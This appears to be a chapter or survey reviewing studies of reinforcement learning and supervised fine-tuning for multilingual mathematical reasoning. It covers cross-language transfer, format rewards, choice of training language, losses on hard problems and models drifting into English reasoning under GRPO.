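In *Parallel Scaling Law*, the first version of the paper that introduced the MTI, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) began with 13 open reasoning models that other groups had trained mainly on English. They tested the models in eleven languages on MATH500, two years of AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They instructed each model to think in the language of the question and started its response with a sentence in that language. Their transfer figures are therefore mostly for reasoning in the question language, unlike those for Huang and colleagues' German-trained model.

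High scores in English did not guarantee high scores in other languages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained with SFT, solved 86.2% of the MATH500 problems in English, 18.4% in Swahili and 17.6% in Telugu. In general, models trained with reinforcement learning had a higher MTI than those trained with SFT, and they improved in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, while the SFT models got worse in those languages. The first version of the paper called reinforcement learning "a crucial solution for the low-resource language dilemma". The revision describes the pattern as observational, because the models also differed in training data and starting points.

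The models' starting points alone could account for much of the pattern in the MTI. All seven reinforcement-learning models started from base models, while five of the six SFT models started from instruct models, which had already learned to follow instructions and answer questions. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, started from a base model and was the one exception to the pattern.

Two of the models show how different starting scores affect the comparison. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 4.4% to 17.6% in Telugu, while OpenThinker2-7B, trained with SFT, fell from 26.6% to 8.4%. The SFT model lost ability in Telugu, or at least stopped using it. But the reinforcement-learning model still finished 9 points below the instruct model from which OpenThinker2-7B started.

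For a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues trained the same instruct model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with SFT and with GRPO on the same 1,000 English problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. GRPO sampled 16 rollouts per problem. The reward was weighted 80% for correct answers, 10% for layout and 10% for language consistency. The table gives MATH500 accuracy in per cent for these runs and for two GRPO runs on translations of the same problems. The last column is the average for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

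| Training | English | Other ten languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 48.5 | 27.4 |
| SFT on English | 76.8 | 48.2 | 22.1 |
| GRPO on English | 79.2 | 51.7 | 29.5 |
| GRPO on English and Russian | 78.4 | 55.8 | 36.3 |
| GRPO on eight languages | 76.6 | 57.8 | 40.5 |

SFT raised accuracy in English by 2 points but lowered it in the low-resource languages by 5.3 points, or 79 correct answers out of 1,500. GRPO improved both, but its low-resource gain of 2.1 points was only 32 answers. Yang and colleagues sampled one answer per question, so chance could account for some of that gain. They warn against drawing a general conclusion from one model, one training set and one test.

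Huang and colleagues' finding that SFT on English raised Bengali scores by 25 points is compatible with these results, because SFT can help a model that has not yet learned to answer and still damage one that has. Their base model could hardly answer Bengali questions before training, whereas Yang and colleagues' instruct model already solved 37.6% of them.

Yang and colleagues also argued in the first version that models that are strong in English rely too much on English-specific patterns, and so transfer less. This conclusion depends heavily on relative gains, which are larger when a model starts low. For example, after GRPO on English, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 0.8% to 15.0% in Tibetan, nearly nineteen times its starting score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 10.4% to 13.6%, so the two models ended 1.4 points apart.

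Measured in points, strong and weak models transferred similar shares of their English gains to other languages. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 20.4 points in English and an average of 13.3 in the other languages, or about 65% as much. The stronger 7B version had a smaller English gain to transfer, 4.4 points, and gained an average of 3.2 in the other languages, or about 73% as much.

### Adding a second training language

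Adding Russian translations of the 1,000 English problems to the training data raised average accuracy across all eleven languages from 54.24% to 57.87%. In the three low-resource languages, average accuracy rose from 29.53% to 36.27%, even though none of them was in the training data. Bengali gained 7.0 points, Swahili 6.8 and Telugu 6.4, compared with 5.0 for Russian, while English accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

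Adding Bengali, German or Chinese instead of Russian gave similar results. English wasn't essential either. Training on Chinese alone gave an average of 55.0%, compared with 58.1% for Chinese and Russian and 58.8% for Chinese, Russian and French.

*IRIS* (2026), a study of Hindi and Marathi, makes a stronger claim for English, describing English problems as necessary for stable multilingual training. Rewards levelled off early when training used only Hindi or only Marathi problems, and rose higher when the mix included English ones. But a model that is better at English problems than Hindi ones will earn more reward on a mixture containing English, even if it has not improved in Hindi. The Chinese–Russian and German-only results also show that English is not necessary in general, though it may matter more when a model is weak in the other training language.

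The added Russian problems doubled the amount of training data, which could explain some of the gain. In a similar experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced their English problems with the same total number of English, Chinese and German ones, and the MGSM average rose from 62.7% to 68.1%. So extra data can't explain every gain from multilingual training. But training on German problems alone raised the average to 71.5%, so using several languages was not what helped most in that experiment.

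Yang and colleagues also tested whether the two languages need to share the same problems, by replacing the Russian translations with 1,000 different Russian problems of similar difficulty. Training on the same problems in both languages did better by 1.0 point, averaged over four tests and eleven languages. The advantage was 1.6 points in low-resource languages outside the training data, and shared problems did at least as well in all twelve comparisons.

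The first version stressed the importance of matched problems, but their effect is modest. A large effect is unlikely because nothing in GRPO's calculation connects an English problem with its Russian translation. Any benefit from matching must be indirect, perhaps because reasoning that earns a reward in both languages gets reinforced twice.

Yang and colleagues continued until the model had eight training languages, adding French, Spanish, German, Bengali, Thai and Chinese in that order. The first version fitted the results with two formulas, where X is the number of training languages:

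MTI = 2.00 × X^0.29

accuracy = 56.98 × X^0.02

It called this relationship the "Parallel Scaling Law". The exponent of 0.02 means that doubling the number of languages multiplies accuracy by about 1.014, so a score of 58% would rise by less than one percentage point. For English alone, the formula predicts an MTI of 2.00, but the measured value was 1.16. The first version took this shortfall as a sign that English-only training teaches English-specific patterns instead of reasoning that works in any language.

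The revision presents the curve as a descriptive fit, not a theoretical law. The team also fitted other curves to the same seven points, which cover two to eight training languages. A straight line explained 95% of the variation in the MTI, a logarithm 97% and the power law 98%. With so few points and such similar fits, the data can't show which curve is right or what would happen with twenty languages.

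Another problem with the MTI curve is that the index averages over the unseen languages, which become fewer as languages are added to training. Nine are unseen when the model is trained on English and Russian, but only Swahili, Japanese and Telugu remain once eight languages are in training. Swahili and Telugu have low starting scores, which make their relative gains large. If the index is calculated from the published accuracies for these same three languages at every step, it still jumps when Russian is added to English, from 1.28 to 3.90, but it no longer climbs steadily afterwards. It moves between 3.4 and 4.5 and ends at 3.63.

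Accuracy kept improving in languages absent from the training data. Swahili rose from 26.2% with two training languages to 33.8% with eight, and Telugu rose from 33.8% to 38.2%. Training on eight languages instead of English alone lowered English accuracy slightly, from 79.2% to 76.6%.

### How much of the gain is learning to answer?

A rise in accuracy can mean that training improved a base model's reasoning, or only that it taught the model to give answers the verifier can parse. Multiple-choice tests can help separate the two because the score for guessing is known. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Base on LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions. Guessing would give about 25%, but the untrained model scored 1.1% in Filipino and 3.4% in Indonesian. Scores this low mean that it usually failed to give an answer that could be parsed. GRPO on German mathematics problems raised the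 two scores to 35.8% and 44.9%. Guessing in the required format would have produced more than half of each gain.

Guessing gives no useful baseline score in mathematics, so it helps to compare base models with instruct models, which are already trained to answer questions. Yang and colleagues trained one of each with GRPO on the same 1,000 English problems. Averaged over all eleven languages, the base model's MATH500 score rose 25.6 points to 52.2%, and the instruct model's rose 3.3 points to 54.2%.

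Dobler and colleagues found a larger difference on school problems. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 49.9 points in its training language and reached 83.3%, while the post-trained Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 points and reached 87.0%. Qwen3-8B had little room to improve, although Yang and colleagues' instruct model had plenty. Ordinary post-training evidently supplies most of what a base model gains in these experiments. Post-training includes practice in mathematics as well as in answering properly, so the difference between the two gains does not measure format alone.

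Some researchers have rewarded answer format without checking whether the answer was right. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a team rewarded a small mathematics model whenever the verifier could extract an answer, even a wrong one. Accuracy rose significantly, though less than with a reward for correct answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, cites a similar experiment in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B just for putting an answer in the required box raised its MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. The model cannot have made this gain by learning which answers were right, because the reward did not depend on correctness.

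Lyu's own experiment measured how scores depend on where a model writes its answer. Lyu scored the same responses twice, once with extraction programs from public code and once with a program that accepts an answer either in the box or in the text. On one set of science questions, the gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with a program that read only the box and 9.8 points with the more tolerant program. Across four pairs of 7B models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 82% of the reported gain came from moving answers into the box.

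On ordinary mathematics problems, this effect was close to zero. Both before and after training, 96% to 97% of responses with a readable answer had it in the box. In a 32B model on multiple-choice tests, the effect accounted for 2.1% of the gain, though with a wide margin of error. These results count against the idea that training on mathematics merely teaches a model where to put its answer. They don't rule out that training teaches the model to reach an answer at all. All of Lyu's tests were in English.

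Worked examples in the prompt provide another check, because they show the model how to answer without training it. Huang and colleagues repeated the MGSM test in seven languages with four such examples. In English, the examples raised the untrained model's score from 63.4% to 69.3% and hardly changed the GRPO-trained model's, so GRPO's gain shrank from 22.4 points to 16.2. Across all seven languages, GRPO's gain shrank from about 31 points to 27, and SFT's from about 12 to 6. Most of GRPO's gain in these languages therefore remains when both models have seen how to answer, while SFT seems to have taught mainly the form of the answers.

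In German, however, the examples lowered the untrained model's score from 33.5% to 26.5%, so the model may still have failed to answer some questions it could solve.

Before GRPO training on English, the model solved 30.9% of MMath500 problems per attempt, but 61.2% at least once in six attempts. After training, it solved 55.7% and 76.3%, respectively. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes the same behaviour in other base models, which often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses but solve complex problems when given enough attempts. Much of the gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems the model could already sometimes solve. The six-attempt score rose only from 75.8% to 78.8% in English, but from 48.1% to 73.9% in German.

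Reliability can still require better decisions during the reasoning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers let Qwen3-4B-Base write its own solutions but substituted the GRPO-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. In one example, the base model missed an overlap between two families of solutions, and the substitutions led it to check for the overlap and get the right answer. Those substitutions improved the mathematics, but others may only have changed the layout, and the 90.5% figure does not separate the two.

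Rewarding correct format affects accuracy much more in some languages than in others. When Yang and colleagues trained their instruct model on English and Russian without the format reward, English accuracy was 75.2%, only 3.2 points below the run with that reward. Japanese accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 62.0% with the reward and 52.4% before training. Because English accuracy changed so little, the drop in Japanese is unlikely to reflect a loss of mathematical ability.

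The doubt is therefore greatest for languages where a base model starts near zero. Huang and colleagues left Thai, Swahili and Bengali out of their test with worked examples, and these were the three languages with the lowest scores before training. SFT on English solutions hardly improved English scores, but it raised Thai scores by about as much as Bengali scores, so learning to answer may explain much of both gains. GRPO added another 17 points in Thai and 21 in Bengali.

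Gains in instruct models are more reliable evidence of transfer to low-resource languages, because those models could already answer questions. Yang and colleagues' instruct model gained 4.2 points in Bengali, 1.4 in Swahili and 0.8 in Telugu after training on English problems alone. With the Russian translations added, it gained 11.2, 8.2 and 7.2 points over its starting scores.

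## Does it matter which language the model is trained in?

The training language matters much more for some models than for others. Dobler and colleagues trained nine models in eleven languages. Qwen3 base models improved by similar amounts overall whether the training problems were in English, German, Thai or Swahili. Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained did best with English problems, and training in most other languages made them much worse at hard mathematics. Training in a low-resource language helped a lot with the kinds of problem used in training, but most of that advantage disappeared on new kinds.

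### Practice problems made from templates

Comparing training languages requires similar problems in every language, at a difficulty that suits the model. Dobler and colleagues generated theirs with *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, which extends the English library *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025). The English library has over 100 tasks, including algebra, geometry, logic and games. Each task has a generator that chooses the numbers, a text template that turns them into a question, and a verifier. For example, one task asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the generator chooses 688 and 716, the verifier checks that the answer is 4.

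Once someone has translated a template, the software can produce any number of problems in the new language. The same random seed produces the same problem in all 14 languages. Some templates needed changes first. English forms most plurals by adding an "s", which doesn't work in many other languages, so a template that listed animals as "3 tigers" now has "tiger: 3".

The team left ten of the 104 tasks untranslated. One was the word ladder, in which the player turns one English word into another a letter at a time. Another was to work out how long a database query took if it started on 05/12/2013 and ended on 06/12/2013. The answer is 31 days if the month comes first and one day if the day comes first.

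Claude Sonnet 4 translated the other 94 tasks, and two native speakers per language checked sample problems in ten languages. No native speakers checked the Bengali, Telugu or Swahili versions, so results in these languages may partly reflect awkward or incorrect wording.

Training started every task at its lowest difficulty. The software made a task harder when more than 70% of the last 32 rollouts were correct, and could make it easier when fewer than 10% were. This keeps the problems useful for GRPO, because a problem of the right difficulty in English may be too hard for the same model in Telugu. A model that was weak in Swahili therefore practised on easier problems than it would have in English.

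### Nine models and two kinds of reward

Six of the nine models were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with a base and a post-trained version of each size. The others were SmolLM3-3B and two Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, all three post-trained. Dobler and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model in each of MGSM's eleven languages, and another on a random mixture of all eleven.

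They trained on 62 tasks and kept 30 for testing. Only 19 of the 62 were algebra, arithmetic or geometry, and many of the rest were puzzles, so the team also tested the models on MGSM and PolyMath. They grouped MGSM and PolyMath's low level as school mathematics, and PolyMath's three upper levels as hard mathematics. Each score averages eight attempts per question.

A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus 0.5 if it followed the required format and 0.5 if the model reasoned in the desired language, which was English in some runs and the language of the question in others. A wrong answer earned nothing, whatever language the model reasoned in. This avoids the flaw in Huang and colleagues' language-consistency reward.

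### What each language gained from each kind of training

The table shows some results for new problems from the 62 training tasks. Each figure is the gain in percentage points, averaged over the nine models, with the reward for English reasoning.

| Training language | English questions | Spanish | French | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
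| German | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.5 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 27.5 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| French | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 32.2 |
| All eleven | 23.8 | 24.2 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

For every test language, training in that same language raised scores the most, but its lead varied widely. Spanish training raised French scores by 24.6 points, only one point less than French training did. Swahili scores rose by 32.2 points with Swahili training, compared with 20.5 with Telugu, the next-best language, and 17.3 with English. Telugu and Swahili are unrelated and use different scripts, so similarity between the languages doesn't explain why Telugu came second.

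English training raised scores in both French and Swahili on these tasks but widened the gap between them. Before training, the nine models averaged 33.6% in French and 17.2% in Swahili, a gap of about 16 points. After English training, the gap was about 21 points. Training the models in the language they were tested in instead narrowed the gap to about 10 points.

Training on a mixture of eleven languages produced a large gain in every language, but never as large as training in that language alone. On average, the mixture scored only 0.3 points below the best other training language for each question language with the Qwen3 base models, and 1.3 points below it with the post-trained Qwen3 models. The mixed runs were the same length as the others, so they included only about 2,900 problems per language, compared with 32,000 in a single-language run. The results therefore show what a developer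 can get from a fixed amount of training, but the mixture was not tested with 32,000 problems in every language.

### New tasks and school mathematics

Swahili training lost most of its advantage on the 30 tasks that the models had not practised. Swahili scores rose by 7.4 points after Swahili training, 6.6 after Bengali training and 5.9 after English training. On some of the new tasks, training in another language worked better than training in the language of the question. Thai training, for example, raised French scores by 9.4 points, while French training raised them by 8.7.

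Gains in school mathematics depended little on whether the model was trained in the language of the questions. In SmolLM3-3B, Swahili training raised Swahili scores on the practised tasks by 45.6 points, while English training raised them by 21.9. On school mathematics in Swahili, the gains were 9.2 and 9.1 points respectively. Averaged over all training languages, the school mathematics gains for questions in the training language and questions in other languages differed by at most 1.1 points in any of the nine models.

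One likely reason is that the templates repeat the same wording. After training on thousands of Swahili problems from 62 tasks, a model may recognise each task from a few set phrases without having become much better at reading Swahili. More varied problems would be a better test. *mAceReason-Math* (2026), also from Apple, provides more than 10,000 such problems in each of 14 languages, translated from a collection of difficult mathematics problems made for RLVR. Until someone repeats the experiment with problems like these, the 32-point gain is weak evidence that training in Swahili would make a model much better at Swahili mathematics in general.

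### German training compared with English

Huang and colleagues found that training in German beat training in English by 8.8 points on MGSM in their smallest model. Dobler and colleagues found no such general advantage. The table shows gains averaged over eleven question languages, weighting new tasks, school mathematics and hard mathematics equally. All these runs used the reward for English reasoning.

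| Model | English training | German training | Thai training | Swahili training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 21.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.8 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.0 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.1 | −0.4 | −2.7 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4 | −5.0 | −5.9 | −7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | −2.3 | −1.7 | −7.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 10.1 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
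| gemma-3-1b-it | 7.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 5.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Training in German worked better than training in English for all three Qwen3 base models, but only by 0.4 to 1.3 points, and Thai did slightly better than German. For the post-trained Qwen3 models, English was clearly the best of the four languages. The team trained each combination of model, language and reward only once, so differences of about a point could be chance.

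The reward for English reasoning probably helps explain why German's advantage was so much smaller here. Huang and colleagues' German-trained model reasoned in English more than their English-trained one did, and rewarding English reasoning in every run should remove much of that difference. But the two teams also used different models and practice problems, so the comparison can't isolate the reward's effect.

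The German run of gemma-3-1b-it supports this explanation. The reward for English failed in that run, and the model ended up reasoning in German on 92% of German questions. Its school-mathematics scores rose by 8.7 points on average, compared with 20.0 after English training. They rose by 17.2 points after Thai training, where the reward for English worked.

### The cost of reasoning in the language of the question

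Dobler and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when they reason in the language of the question by training models on the same language with each of the two language rewards. A reward can only reinforce behaviour that occurs, so they rewarded reasoning in the language of the question only where the model already did this in at least 2.5% of its attempts before this training. This ruled out most languages for SmolLM3 and the post-trained Qwen3 models, so the main comparison used the three Qwen3 base models and the two Gemma models.

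The language rewards usually worked, with some odd exceptions. On questions in the training language, models rewarded for reasoning in English did so in 90.7% of rollouts, and models rewarded for reasoning in the language of the question did so in 94.9%. One exception was Qwen3-4B-Base, which before training reasoned in Chinese on 51% of Chinese questions and in English on 24%. After training in Chinese with a reward for English, it reasoned in Chinese on 90% and in English on only 3%.

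Compared with rewarding reasoning in another language, rewarding reasoning in English gave accuracy 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model, with an average of 2.8. These figures leave out eight of the 50 comparisons, in which one of the rewards failed to control the reasoning language. Including them lowers the average to 2.4 points. This gap is much smaller than the drops other researchers found, some of ten points or more, when they forced a model to reason in another language at test time or after brief training. Longer training to reason in the language probably accounts for part of the difference.

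Rewarding a model for reasoning in the training language instead of English reduced its gains more in low-resource languages. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained in French and tested in French on tasks outside its training, it gained 26.2 points if rewarded for reasoning in French and 29.6 if rewarded for reasoning in English. When it was trained and tested in Swahili, it gained 18.1 points with the reward for Swahili reasoning and 27.4 with the reward for English. The difference was about 3 points in French and 9 in Swahili. Averaged over the five models, the difference was also larger for Bengali and Telugu than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

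Some models became worse than before training. Training in Swahili lowered gemma-3-1b-it's school mathematics scores when the model was rewarded for reasoning in Swahili, but raised them when it was rewarded for reasoning in English. The same thing happened to gemma-3-4b-it with Bengali training, but not to gemma-3-1b-it with Bengali or gemma-3-4b-it with Swahili. A training language that works for one model may therefore not work for another, even within the same family.

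On questions in languages outside the training data, the advantage of the English reward grew to 4.0 points. One reason may be that models trained to reason in one language often used that language for questions in other languages. They reasoned in the training language in 51% of these rollouts, in the language of the question in 35%, and in English in 9%. Models trained on the eleven-language mixture with the same type of reward reasoned in the language of the question, even when it was outside the training data.

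### Losses in hard mathematics

The post-trained Qwen3 models became much worse at hard mathematics questions. Before training, the three models solved 26.6%, 38.8% and 39.5% of the questions in PolyMath's upper levels. Averaged over the eleven training languages, their accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percentage points on questions in the training language and by 14 to 21 points on questions in other languages. Their school-mathematics scores rose slightly in the same runs. The table shows the change in accuracy on hard questions by training language, in percentage points averaged over 18 question languages.

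| Training language | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.4 | −4.2 | −3.9 |
| Spanish | −7.2 | −19.2 | −8.6 |
| German | −13.4 | −22.6 | −12.7 |
| Thai | −20.8 | −24.7 | −10.4 |
| Telugu | −23.0 | −18.5 | −28.5 |
| Swahili | −16.2 | −25.5 | −25.7 |
| All eleven | −12.8 | −22.4 | −8.9 |

Training in English caused only small losses. The puzzles were the same in every language, so they alone can't explain the larger losses from training in other languages. A change in the language of reasoning can't explain all of those losses either. According to *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, even before this training, post-trained Qwen3 models usually reasoned in English when questions were in languages other than English, Chinese and Russian. For a language such as Thai, rewarding the models for reasoning in English therefore mostly reinforced what they already did.

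The most extreme results suggest that the models may have stopped finishing their answers. After Swahili training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy in English fell from 39.1% to 1.3% on hard questions but hardly changed on school questions, going from 95.6% to 95.4%. It would be strange for a model to forget nearly all harder mathematics and keep nearly all school mathematics. The tests cut off each response at 16,384 tokens, and hard problems usually need more working. Training also excluded rollouts that passed this limit, so it did not discourage them. Dobler and colleagues do not identify a cause, but comparing response lengths before and after training would be a simple way to test this explanation.

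Adding some English problems did not reliably prevent the losses. Qwen3-4B still lost 22.4 points in the mixed runs, where about one in eleven problems was in English. *IRIS* proposes that English problems preserve a model's existing reasoning while it learns to express that reasoning in Hindi or Marathi. This idea fits the results for hard mathematics better than those for practised tasks, where models improved substantially without any English problems. But the team trained on either English alone or equal shares of eleven languages, so it is unclear how much English a mixture would need.

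The problem was much less severe in the other post-trained models. SmolLM3-3B started with about the same score on hard mathematics as Qwen3-1.7B, but on average it gained 0.7 points on questions in the training language and lost 1.2 on questions in other languages, though it lost 5.0 points after Swahili training. The Gemma models stayed level or improved slightly on average, and the Qwen3 base models gained 6 to 17 points from very low starting scores.

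Swahili and Telugu training caused a different loss in the post-trained Qwen3 models. Nine of the test tasks use English words or sentences even when the instructions are in another language. One asks in Spanish for the word "palpation" spelled backwards. With instructions in English, Qwen3-4B's score on these tasks fell by 19.2 points after Swahili training and by 13.6 after Telugu training. With instructions in the training language, it rose by 6.6 and 7.6 points. A developer who tested the Swahili-trained model only in Swahili would have missed the drop with English instructions.

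Dobler and colleagues say this loss is limited to Swahili and Telugu training, but their detailed results for Qwen3-4B also include a smaller drop of 5.4 points after Bengali training. With only one run per language, it is hard to know whether that drop would recur. The losses in hard mathematics are much less likely to be due to chance, because they appeared in all three post-trained Qwen3 models and were larger with every other training language than with English.

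Different training settings might have reduced these losses. The team used the same settings for all the models and languages, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Such a penalty might have preserved more of the models' earlier abilities, but it could also have limited what they gained from training. The team did not test this, so the losses may be due as much to these settings as to training in languages other than English.

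## Why do models trained on correct answers drift into reasoning in English?

A correct answer earns the same reward in every language, but many models solve more problems when they reason in English. If a model's English attempts at a Ukrainian question succeed more often than its Ukrainian ones, GRPO makes English reasoning more likely next time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this drift cross-lingual collapse in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*. In one of their runs, a model switched from reasoning about Ukrainian problems mostly in Ukrainian to reasoning almost entirely in English, while its accuracy rose by 17.1 points. Other models improved while still reasoning in the language of the question.

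### Three models in five languages

Park and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate the GSM8K training problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They then trained three small instruct models with GRPO, one language at a time, rewarding correct answers. To track the reasoning language, they removed the formulas from each chain of thought and sorted the remaining words by script. This separates out English words because none of the five languages uses the Latin alphabet. But headings such as "Step 1" and abbreviated units also count as English, so a small English share doesn't mean that the model reasoned in English.

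Before training, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B solved 53.8% of the Ukrainian test problems. Between about the 100th and 250th training steps, its accuracy rose sharply as Ukrainian words nearly vanished from its reasoning. It finished at 70.9%, with 0.3% of its words in Ukrainian. Its accuracy on the English version of the test barely changed, from 80.2% to 80.8%, so much of the Ukrainian gain probably came from using an ability the model already had in English.

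For each run, the table shows the GSM8K gain in percentage points and the share of words in the question's language after training.

| Training and question language | OLMo 2 1B: gain | Share (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: gain | Share (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B: gain | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 34.3 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 94.1 | 1.3 | 92.9 |
| Japanese | 45.4 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 96.4 | 7.5 | 95.8 |
| Korean | 39.9 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 82.4 | 3.5 | 94.3 |
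| Thai | 27.2 | 1.4 | 16.3 | 84.1 | 31.7 | 8.3 |
| Ukrainian | 37.8 | 0.3 | 17.1 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 99.3 |

OLMo 2, whose pretraining text was mostly English, switched to English in all five languages. Llama switched only in Ukrainian, and Qwen only in Thai. Park and colleagues describe a gradient from almost no drift in Chinese and Japanese to catastrophic drift in Thai and Ukrainian, but this oversimplifies the results for Llama and Qwen, the two multilingual models. Llama kept at least 84% of its words in Thai on Thai questions, and Qwen did the same in Ukrainian.

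Llama's Thai run is the clearest evidence that a large gain on school problems doesn't require a switch to English. Its accuracy on them rose by 16.3 points, almost as much as in Ukrainian, while 84% of its words remained Thai. On the harder MATH500 problems, however, it gained only 5.8 points, compared with 12.0 for the Ukrainian run.

Larger models behaved similarly in the team's few runs. In both the Chinese and Korean runs, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 switched to English, while Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 90% of its words in the language of the question. The team didn't repeat the Thai or Ukrainian runs at this size.

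### How GRPO comes to favour English

One Korean training problem is to find the combined age of two brothers. Qwen solved it once in Korean and once in English, and both solutions reached 32 and earned the full reward. The verifier checks only the number, so training favors reasoning in English only if it leads to the right number more often.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Ukrainian question, six in Ukrainian and two in English. Two of the Ukrainian attempts and both English ones are correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. GRPO then gives each correct attempt an advantage of +1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1. The advantages add up to −2 for the Ukrainian attempts and +2 for the English ones.

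GRPO reinforces the two correct Ukrainian rollouts as strongly as the two English ones, so training can improve Ukrainian reasoning too. But the first few words of a rollout usually determine its language, and they receive the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. In this group, GRPO raises the probability of a Ukrainian opening twice and lowers it four times, while it raises the probability of an English opening twice and never lowers it.

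An extra reward for reasoning in Ukrainian changes these sums. The effect depends on the size of the reward and on whether rollouts with wrong answers also receive it. The table compares four reward schemes for the same eight rollouts.

| Reward scheme | Correct in Ukrainian | Wrong in Ukrainian | Correct in English | Sum for Ukrainian | Sum for English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.00 | +2.00 |
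| Half-point bonus for Ukrainian, if correct | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −1.15 | +1.15 |
| Half-point bonus for Ukrainian, even if wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| Correctness and Ukrainian worth half a point each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.15 | −1.15 |

Both half-point bonuses weaken the push towards English without reversing it. Giving correctness and language equal weight does reverse it, but a wrong answer in Ukrainian then gets the same reward as a correct one in English.

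For any group that mixes the two languages, the sum for Ukrainian is

sum = n × s × (1 − s) × (r_U − r_E) / std r

Here n is the number of rollouts, s is the share that reason in Ukrainian, and r_U and r_E are the average rewards in Ukrainian and English. When only correct answers are rewarded, this gives 8 × 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.33 − 1) / 0.5, or −2.

The direction of the drift depends only on which language has the higher average reward. If all answers reasoned in Ukrainian earn a half-point bonus, even wrong ones, training will favour Ukrainian as long as accuracy in Ukrainian is less than 50 percentage points below accuracy in English. If only correct answers earn the bonus, Ukrainian accuracy must be more than two thirds of English accuracy.

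The size of the push also depends on how mixed the group is. If all eight rollouts are in Ukrainian, s is 1 and there is no push in either direction. Drift should therefore start slowly while English attempts are rare, then speed up as they become common. Once Ukrainian attempts have disappeared, a reward for Ukrainian has no effect because there are no attempts to reinforce. This pattern fits the sudden switch in Llama's Ukrainian run, although the formula leaves out clipping and differences in length between rollouts.

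### What sets off the switch

A higher success rate in English doesn't explain why Llama switched to English in Ukrainian but not in Thai. Llama started with similar accuracy in both, 53.8% in Ukrainian and 58.3% in Thai. Qwen started with between 34% and 39% accuracy in Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, but switched only in Thai.

The amount of English in the models' reasoning before training fits the results better. Subtracting the reported changes from the final figures gives Llama a starting English share of 16.0% in Ukrainian and at most 8.8% in the other four languages, and gives Qwen 9.4% in Thai and at most 7.9% elsewhere. Each model switched to English in the language where it already used the most English, as the formula suggests. But Qwen's margin is small, and the paper gives two incompatible figures for Llama's starting share of Ukrainian words, 82.9% and 97.9%. If the higher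 one is right, Llama used hardly any English in its Ukrainian reasoning before training.

Harder training problems can also trigger the switch. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Korean school problems for 2,000 steps, then repeated the run with about 7,000 harder problems added. They also trained the model with SFT on Korean translations of the solutions to both sets. The table shows the results in per cent.

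| Korean training | GSM8K accuracy | Korean words | MATH500 accuracy | Korean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, school problems | 43.1 | 94.0 | 27.1 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, school and harder problems | 47.5 | 14.5 | 46.7 | 2.1 |
| SFT, school and harder problems | 42.5 | 96.8 | 30.9 | 94.5 |

The model trained with the harder problems switched to English even on the school problems, where its accuracy rose by only 4.4 points. Outside mathematics, it also used less Korean: on a Korean test of general knowledge, 23.4% of its words were Korean, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on school problems alone, though its accuracy was only 1.9 points higher.

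The team's explanation is that harder problems widen the advantage of English reasoning. The scores before training don't clearly support this. Qwen scored 35 points higher in English than in Korean on GSM8K, but only 28 points higher on MATH500, which is harder. These figures compare English questions with Korean ones, so they are only a rough guide to how much English reasoning helps on a Korean question.

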